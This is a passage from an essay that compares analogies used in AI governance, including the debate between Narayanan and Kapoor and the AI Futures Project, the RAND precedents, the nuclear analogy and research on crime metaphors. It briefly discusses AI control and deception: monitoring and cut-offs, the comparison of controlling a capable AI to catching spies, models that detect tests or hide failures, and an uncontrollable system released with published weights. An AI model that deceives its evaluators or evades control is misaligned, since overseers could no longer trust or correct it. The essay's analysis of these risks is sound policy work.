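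They expect AI to spread slowly for similar reasons, especially where mistakes are costly. Organisations usually try a system on minor tasks before trusting it with important ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as fast as possible stole them, its owner would switch it off long before anyone put one like it in charge of a factory. This answers the first objection, because people would have many small failures to learn from.

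They also find the older cases encouraging about competition. Steamboat owners, clothing manufacturers and early airlines all neglected safety because other people were harmed, and regulation stopped this by making companies pay for the harm. Among self-driving car companies, the cautious Waymo pulled ahead, while the more aggressive Cruise lost its licence and closed.

Narayanan and Kapoor look to methods of control between trusting an AI completely and having a person approve its every action. Engineers already use automatic cut-offs, limits on access, constant monitoring and actions that can be reversed. Narayanan and Kapoor consider deceptive behaviour by models "a mere engineering problem", though an important one, and expect AI to help detect it. They call catastrophe from a misaligned AI "speculative", meaning that the true risk might be zero and that research could show whether it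 is.

Treating AI as exceptional could also be dangerous. Licensing, for example, could leave people dependent on a few similar models. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) points out that nuclear weapons controls worked as well as they did because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no equivalent bottleneck, and openly available models are only months behind the best ones. The paper favors using those months to strengthen hospitals, power grids and the screening of synthetic DNA orders. Computer security offers a precedent, since automated tools have found bugs on a superhuman scale for years. Anyone could download them, but defenders gained more because they had better access to their own systems.

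Crawford's argument for many layers partly supports these comparisons. Seat belts, traffic lights, crumple zones and driving tests would each fail as the only road-safety measure, but together they have saved many lives. His objection to all-or-nothing thinking applies to much of the criticism of these comparisons. A test that an AI model sometimes recognises can still catch faults that the model doesn't hide. A code like those used for electrical safety can still require a company to secure its model's weights, even if the code is two years out of date.

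In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, the AI Futures Project argues that the boldest users set the pace of adoption, not the most careful institutions. The group's forecasters also wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress. The reply cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors had used ChatGPT in clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their hospitals. Doctronic's record supports both sides, because its prescription renewals advanced slowly under doctors' review, while its health chatbot spread widely without needing a waiver.

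The AI Futures Project accepts that ordinary controls work on weak systems, but it compares controlling a much more capable adversary to dealing with espionage. An intelligence agency with excellent computer security still has to worry about whether its own employees are spies. The group also thinks a risk shouldn't be dismissed just because it is speculative. In early March 2020, some people discounted the possibility of a COVID-19 pandemic because it depended on unproven assumptions, even though the uncertainty was a good reason to prepare.

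Narayanan and Kapoor have the better argument about hospitals, banks and other careful customers. Their argument is weakest inside the AI companies, where slow adoption doesn't protect anyone. They expect the risks to come mainly from deploying AI rather than developing it, but the break-ins of 2026 happened during development. They also concede that attackers don't have to wait for organisations to change their habits, and that the transition won't be smooth by default.

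### What would change each side's mind

In November 2025, members of both camps wrote a joint article in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. In it, one group expects AI to transform the world radically within a decade, while the other expects gradual, year-on-year economic growth. These forecasts differ enough that events could show which is right, but perhaps too late to help the people writing the rules.

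Narayanan says his framework holds "unless and until" there is a sudden break with the past, such as one caused by recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. He adds that a company could announce recursive self-improvement when a model had merely suggested many small changes to its own design or data, and software had tested them and kept the ones that worked. The convincing evidence would be AI that replaced the inventive work of the whole research community.

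The 2025 essay also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly in teams, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Ben Wilson of the forecasting site Metaculus reported a statistical tie between ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots on a mix of questions. The professionals had been well ahead in the spring of 2025. The prediction has held so far, but a clear and repeated lead for the bots on political questions would refute it.

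Two other observations would count against the normal-technology view. One is rapid adoption in work where errors are dangerous, such as hospitals letting AI prescribe without review within a year or two. The other is a lasting advantage for attackers over defenders in computer security, because much of its supporters' case against restricting models depends on defenders having the advantage. Such tests are especially useful because the view is otherwise hard to pin down. In a guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, the pair raise the possibility that it is "almost tautological".

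The critics of the older oversight models could also be wrong. The AI Futures Project wrote in 2025 that recursive self-improvement would probably begin within two to ten years. If AI research were highly automated by 2035 but had not sped up much, that would be strong evidence against that forecast. Korzekwa would have less reason to worry if dangerous failures kept appearing first in small and visible forms and the fixes still worked in more capable AI systems.

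The claim that AI tests don't carry over to real use is the easiest to check. Before a release, a developer could publish how often it expects the model to make certain errors or exceed its instructions. Outside auditors could then compare the forecast with records of actual use. If the forecasts were accurate for several generations of models, including models that detected signs of being tested, Stanovsky and colleagues would have to accept that testing can work without a causal theory. Forecasts that were repeatedly far off would show that passing a test should count for much less in AI than it does in the older industries.

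A few years without serious incidents would settle much less, because one side would credit good engineering and the other would suspect that the models had learned to hide their failures. To find out which was right, people would need incident reports, records of what models did, and protection for employees who disclose problems. Narayanan and Kapoor support reporting requirements and whistleblower protection however AI develops, so governments can begin collecting this evidence before the two sides agree.

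They see no such agreement about publishing models' weights. If AI is a normal technology, open models spread power and help defenders. If it isn't, publishing weights could release an uncontrollable system that nobody can shut down. Nobody can recall published weights, so governments will have to decide on publication before the evidence is in.

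## Who makes these comparisons, and do they change policy?

Governments that must decide before the evidence is in get much of their advice as comparisons. In October 2026, for example, Brad Smith of Microsoft remarked that AI has fewer safety rules than milk. The remark makes the existing AI rules look absurdly weak whether or not AI resembles milk. Comparisons of this kind may persuade people that something should be done, but they don't help anyone decide what to do.

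### Fifty-five ways to describe AI

Matthijs Maas's survey for the Institute for Law & AI sorts its 55 analogies into five groups.

| Group | Examples | What the example draws attention to |
|---|---|---|
| Essence: what AI is | A product, a black box, an alien | For a product, safety rules and purchasing |
| Operation: how AI works | A pattern-matcher, an evolutionary process | For evolution, unpredictable results |
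| Relation: how people relate to AI | A tool, an animal, a legal person | For an animal, who answers for what it does |
| Function: how people use AI | An adviser, a judge, a weapon | For a judge, bias and fair procedure |
| Impact: AI's side effects | A pollutant, a catastrophic risk | For a pollutant, the energy that training uses |

Maas describes five points at which such descriptions can affect policy:

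1. They influence what people invent. Calling electric cars "computers on wheels" reportedly helped keep engineers interested after General Motors cancelled its early model.
2. They influence which researchers study a technology, and with what methods.
3. They help decide which problems get political attention. Graphic accounts of injuries helped campaigns against blinding lasers and landmines, but did less for the campaign against "killer robots".
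4. They frame the choice of policy. Early debates about nanotechnology leaned heavily on asbestos and genetically modified organisms.
5. They guide courts and legislatures in applying old laws to new things.

The effect of these comparisons is easiest to see in the courts, because judges often have to fit a new technology into an existing legal category. Artists suing the makers of image generators have called the generators collage tools that store compressed copies of their work. Others reply that a generator is more like an inspector who measures every picture and keeps none, which would make the training much easier to defend under copyright law. American law also protects websites from liability for what their users post. A chatbot might share some of that protection if a court treats it like a search engine, but not if the court treats it as the author of its answers.

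Outside the courts, it's harder to tell what a comparison has changed. The US military spent years describing the internet as a "domain" of war, like land or sea, and Maas links this to the creation of US Cyber Command. But officials who already wanted a new command would have had good reason to choose that word.

Comparisons between institutions also rest on unstated assumptions about the technology. Someone who proposes an International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for AI implies that AI has something like uranium for inspectors to count. Maas recommends asking which other comparisons would fit the same feature, what each comparison hides, and which agencies or interest groups it favours.

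Even a law that makes no comparisons can write a mistaken picture of a technology into its definitions. In the 1990s, American export controls on "high-performance computers" set thresholds as if computing were changing far more slowly than it was. The FRONTIER Act's threshold of 10²⁶ operations could go out of date in the same way.

### Four precedents from RAND

In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2024) compared AI with four technologies. He chose them mainly because influential people were already proposing to copy how governments and scientists had handled them. He concluded that none is a perfect match, but that each might suit some kinds of AI.

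| Precedent | What happened | Where it might fit AI |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear technology | States tracked materials, tests and missiles. Ten countries have acquired weapons, though President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 might have them by the 1970s | Very dangerous AI that is expensive to build and needs physical parts that inspectors can monitor |
| The internet | Its developers agreed on open technical standards, with early government funding | AI that poses little risk |
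| Encryption | American export controls failed to stop the spread of software and knowledge | Mainly a warning |
| Genetic engineering | Scientists paused some experiments until they had agreed on safety rules | AI that is easy to obtain but may be very dangerous |

The encryption case is directly relevant to permits for publishing a model's weights. Vermeer advises policymakers to be wary of any scheme that depends on controlling the distribution of software or weights, because the government failed to control the spread of encryption programs and faced free-speech objections when it tried.

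Genetic engineering is a relevant precedent for anyone who wants AI developers to pause. In the 1970s, biologists who worried that modified microbes might cause cancer in people called for a voluntary halt to certain experiments, and laboratories everywhere observed it. In 1975, about 140 people, including a Soviet delegation, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that the research could continue under restrictions. The next attempt at restraint was less successful. In 2018, a Chinese scientist announced the birth of babies whose genes he had edited, in violation of Chinese regulations. Other researchers had known about the work and had not stopped it.

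The first pause succeeded partly because the researchers were few and largely agreed about the danger. Vermeer finds no such agreement among AI researchers. The precedent therefore gives little reason to expect a voluntary pause in AI to hold, although it shows that scientists can organise one.

In the journal *Critical AI*, the legal scholar Ellen Goodman considers proposals to regulate AI like nuclear weapons, consumer products, drugs or pollution. She expects the law to borrow from many precedents without committing to one. This is surely right, but someone drafting a bill still has to decide which part of each precedent to borrow.

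### What researchers do with the nuclear comparison

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons about AI from nuclear history. They cover the first years of a powerful technology, rivalry between states, international institutions, and domestic safety rules. According to the review, researchers use the comparison in three ways that don't require AI and nuclear weapons to be closely alike. It makes this point in response to critics, who often object that AI is software with countless uses, mostly in private hands, while a nuclear weapon is a physical object that states control.

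These comparisons can supply concepts. Some researchers have adapted the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which countries hold back from seeking dominance through AI because their rivals could sabotage the attempt. Comparisons can also make drastic proposals easier to discuss. In the 1940s, serious people considered handing all dangerous nuclear work to an international body, so proposing a similar plan for AI at least has a precedent.

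The third use is to learn from failures. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, the American proposal for international control of atomic energy, because it saw the plan as a way to preserve the American lead. Some scholars conclude that an AI treaty that locks in one country's advantage will fail too. This use requires the two cases to be more alike than the review suggests. A failure in the 1940s is a warning about AI only if the same cause would operate again, and showing that takes as much evidence as showing that a past success can be copied. Here the cause is quite general, since few countries would willingly sign away their chance to catch up.

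The review included only works that engaged with nuclear history and made recommendations for AI. That would tend to leave out anyone who saw no lessons for AI in nuclear history, so the review is better evidence of how researchers use the comparison than of how good it is.

### From world bodies to insurance policies

The most prominent comparisons of 2023 mostly concerned the whole world or the whole industry. Sam Altman suggested an American licensing agency and an international body like the IAEA. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, called for a pause that Vermeer compares to the one in genetics. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, organised a statement supporting the kind of openness and broad access that the internet's developers had favoured.

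By 2024, researchers were debating an FDA for AI, and others wanted a government project modelled on the Manhattan Project. The European Union's AI Act drew on product-safety law. In 2025 and 2026, much of the American discussion turned to domestic institutions such as licensed verifiers, insurers and medical boards. Similarly, earlier studies of the nuclear comparison often looked at the discovery of fission and the first attempts to control it, while later ones looked more at inspections, treaties and the safety of power plants.

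These are well-known examples rather than a count, and people still make the older comparisons. But the change makes sense, because a legislator writing a bill needs to know who inspects, who pays and what happens after a failure, and can find answers in existing insurance markets or licensing boards. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* likewise suggests that the EU's law and new government institutes for AI safety created a demand for practical advice. If so, the comparisons are at least as much a result of policy as an influence on it.

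Governments also tend to use the powers they already have. In June 2026, after three years of debate about new agencies, the United States still had none that could act against Anthropic's models, so officials used export controls, which few people had proposed as a model for approving AI.

### Comparisons and careers

People often compare AI with something they know from their own work. For example, doctors made several of the proposals for licensing medical AI, and Mozilla, which recommends openness, publishes open-source software. Some proposers could also benefit from their own proposals. Trout's employer might gain from wider use of insurance, and Altman's company might gain from licences that smaller competitors couldn't afford.

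None of this shows that their proposals are wrong. An insurance specialist is more likely than most people to know how insurers inspect a factory. A person's field is also a better guide to which comparison they discuss than to whether they approve of it. Schwarcz and Abraham specialise in insurance and Allensworth in licensing, yet all three are among the sharpest critics of what they study. A proposer's interest is mainly a reason to examine more closely the assumptions that serve that interest, such as assumptions about how well an insurer can tell a safe AI company from a careless one.

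Some advocates collect comparisons. *analogy bank for ai safety*, an online collection for people who argue for AI safety, gives the example that governments should regulate AI because they regulate cigarettes, which do more harm than good, and AI might too. The page adds that the two must be similar in the relevant ways. That condition is hard to meet here, because governments regulate cigarettes largely to make people smoke less, and most supporters of AI regulation don't want people simply to use less AI.

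### Beasts and viruses

Psychologists have tested whether a metaphor can change which policies people support, and the best-known experiments are about crime. For *Metaphors We Think With* (2011), Thibodeau and Boroditsky gave 485 students a short report about rising crime in an invented city called Addison. Half read that crime was a "wild beast preying on" the city and half that it was a "virus infecting" it, with the same crime figures in both versions. The students then wrote what the city should do.

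Of those who read about a beast, 74 percent favoured enforcement, such as more police or longer sentences. Of those who read about a virus, 56 percent did, and the rest preferred social reforms such as better schools. Only 3 percent of the students named the metaphor as the most influential part of the report, while most pointed to the statistics.

Four more online experiments tested how this worked. When the reports differed by only one word, "beast" or "virus", there was still a gap of 71 to 54 percent. The gap disappeared when people thought of a synonym for one of the words and then read a report without the metaphor. When people were asked which subject to investigate further, 40 percent of the beast group chose police or prisons, compared with 22 percent of the virus group. The metaphor made no significant difference when it came at the end of the report instead of the beginning. Thibodeau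 and Boroditsky concluded that an early metaphor influences how people interpret the facts that follow.

Another team could not reproduce the effect. In *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014) ran four experiments and added a neutral version that called crime "a problem". People ranked five policies, and the researchers counted how many of each person's top two involved enforcement. In the largest experiment, with 1,026 people, the beast group was, if anything, slightly less keen on enforcement, averaging 1.05, compared with 1.09 for the virus group and 1.10 for the neutral group.

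In the two experiments that measured people's views before and after reading, support for enforcement rose whichever version they read. The average in the American experiment rose from 0.75 to 1.15. Reading about a crime wave seems to have mattered much more than which metaphor described it.

Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015) replied in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* that people had come to see one of the five policies, neighbourhood watch programmes, differently. On a scale from 0 (reform) to 100 (enforcement), people rated the programmes at 59 in 2011 and 37 by 2014. When Thibodeau and Boroditsky counted the programmes as reform, they found the effect in the other team's data as well.

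Reclassifying an answer after seeing the results is weak support, because there are usually several ways to do it and one may give the expected result by chance. Their new experiment with 521 people is better evidence. It left out the disputed policy and asked people to choose between street patrols and education, and they report that the metaphor still affected people's choices.

Christmann and Göhring (2016), in *A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning*, tested 115 people and reported a successful replication, but their results were inconclusive. They found the effect only after excluding people who had suggested equal amounts of enforcement and reform, about a quarter of the total, and testing for a difference in only one direction. When they counted the mixed answers as the original study had, the difference was no longer significant.

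A metaphor may therefore shift opinion a little in some conditions, but the effect is fragile. Even in the original experiment, most people who read about a virus still wanted enforcement. These studies also measured what people thought minutes after reading one paragraph. A senator working on an AI bill hears rival comparisons for months, along with arguments from lobbyists and staff, which should weaken the effect of any one comparison. But these studies can't rule out that a comparison everybody repeats for years has more influence than a word in an experiment.

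### What the public compares AI with

In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked Americans to complete the sentence "AI is like…" and explain their answer. They collected 11,790 usable metaphors between May 2023 and August 2024 and grouped most of them into 20 types. The most common were a tool and a brain, at 10 percent each, and a search engine, at 9 percent. Others included an assistant, a child, a genie and a god. Only 57 people, or 0.5 percent, compared AI to a thief.

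None of the 20 types is a dangerous industry or a regulated hazard. People were asked how AI works rather than how to govern it, so few were likely to answer "a nuclear reactor". Still, when a politician compares AI with reactors or fire codes, most voters probably wouldn't have thought of the comparison themselves.

Metaphors that treated AI as something like a person grew by 34 percent over the period, with more people describing a teacher or a friend and fewer describing a computer. People who compared AI to a god or a brain tended to trust it more, and those who compared it to a thief trusted it less. Cheng and colleagues conducted a survey, not an experiment like those on crime, so their results don't show that the metaphor caused the trust. Somebody who already distrusts AI is more likely to call it a thief.

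If more people come to think of AI as a friend or teacher, they might find licensing more natural than product testing, even though software has no career that losing a license could end.

### Is an analogy evidence?

Matthew Barnett, who writes about the future of AI, argued in 2024 that most analogies about AI risk are weak evidence and that people should use far fewer of them. The argument was about how AI systems will behave, but much of it also applies to comparisons between institutions.

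The main complaint is that people pick the analogy that suits their conclusion. Some people worried about AI compare training it to raising a chimpanzee, which may seem affectionate when young and still attack its owner as an adult. The comparison shows that a well-treated creature can turn out to be dangerous, but not that AI is likely to be dangerous, since one could just as well compare AI to a golden retriever. Barnett accepts analogies for explaining an idea or showing that something is possible. Using them as evidence of what is likely would require gathering all the relevant cases, including the inconvenient ones, and seeing how often each result occurred.

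It is fair to ask people who want to copy older institutions to count the unfavourable examples too. Anyone who cites Underwriters Laboratories in favour of private testers should also consider the credit-rating agencies, and anyone who cites nuclear insurers should consider the cyber insurers. But there are only a handful of such industries, and they differ in so many ways that a success rate calculated from them would mean little.

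Critics replied that nobody can reason about something new without comparing it to something familiar. Barnett's own description of the future, in which AI systems are born into human society and shaped by it, reminded one critic of children. An open comparison may be easier to challenge than a hidden one because its assumptions are visible. Others suggested pairing each analogy with a rival and explaining which fits better, or treating the analogy as the start of an investigation.

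Analogies with institutions are particularly useful as starting points, because they can suggest mechanisms that people can then test on AI. The factory mutuals refused to insure a mill without sprinklers. An AI insurer could similarly refuse to cover an agent that can delete a customer's files when no backup exists. Researchers could then compare the losses of customers who had to meet this condition with those of similar customers who did not. Much lower losses among the first group would support the condition, while equal losses would mean it had failed. Either way, the judgment would rest on evidence from AI rather than on the resemblance between AI companies and mills.
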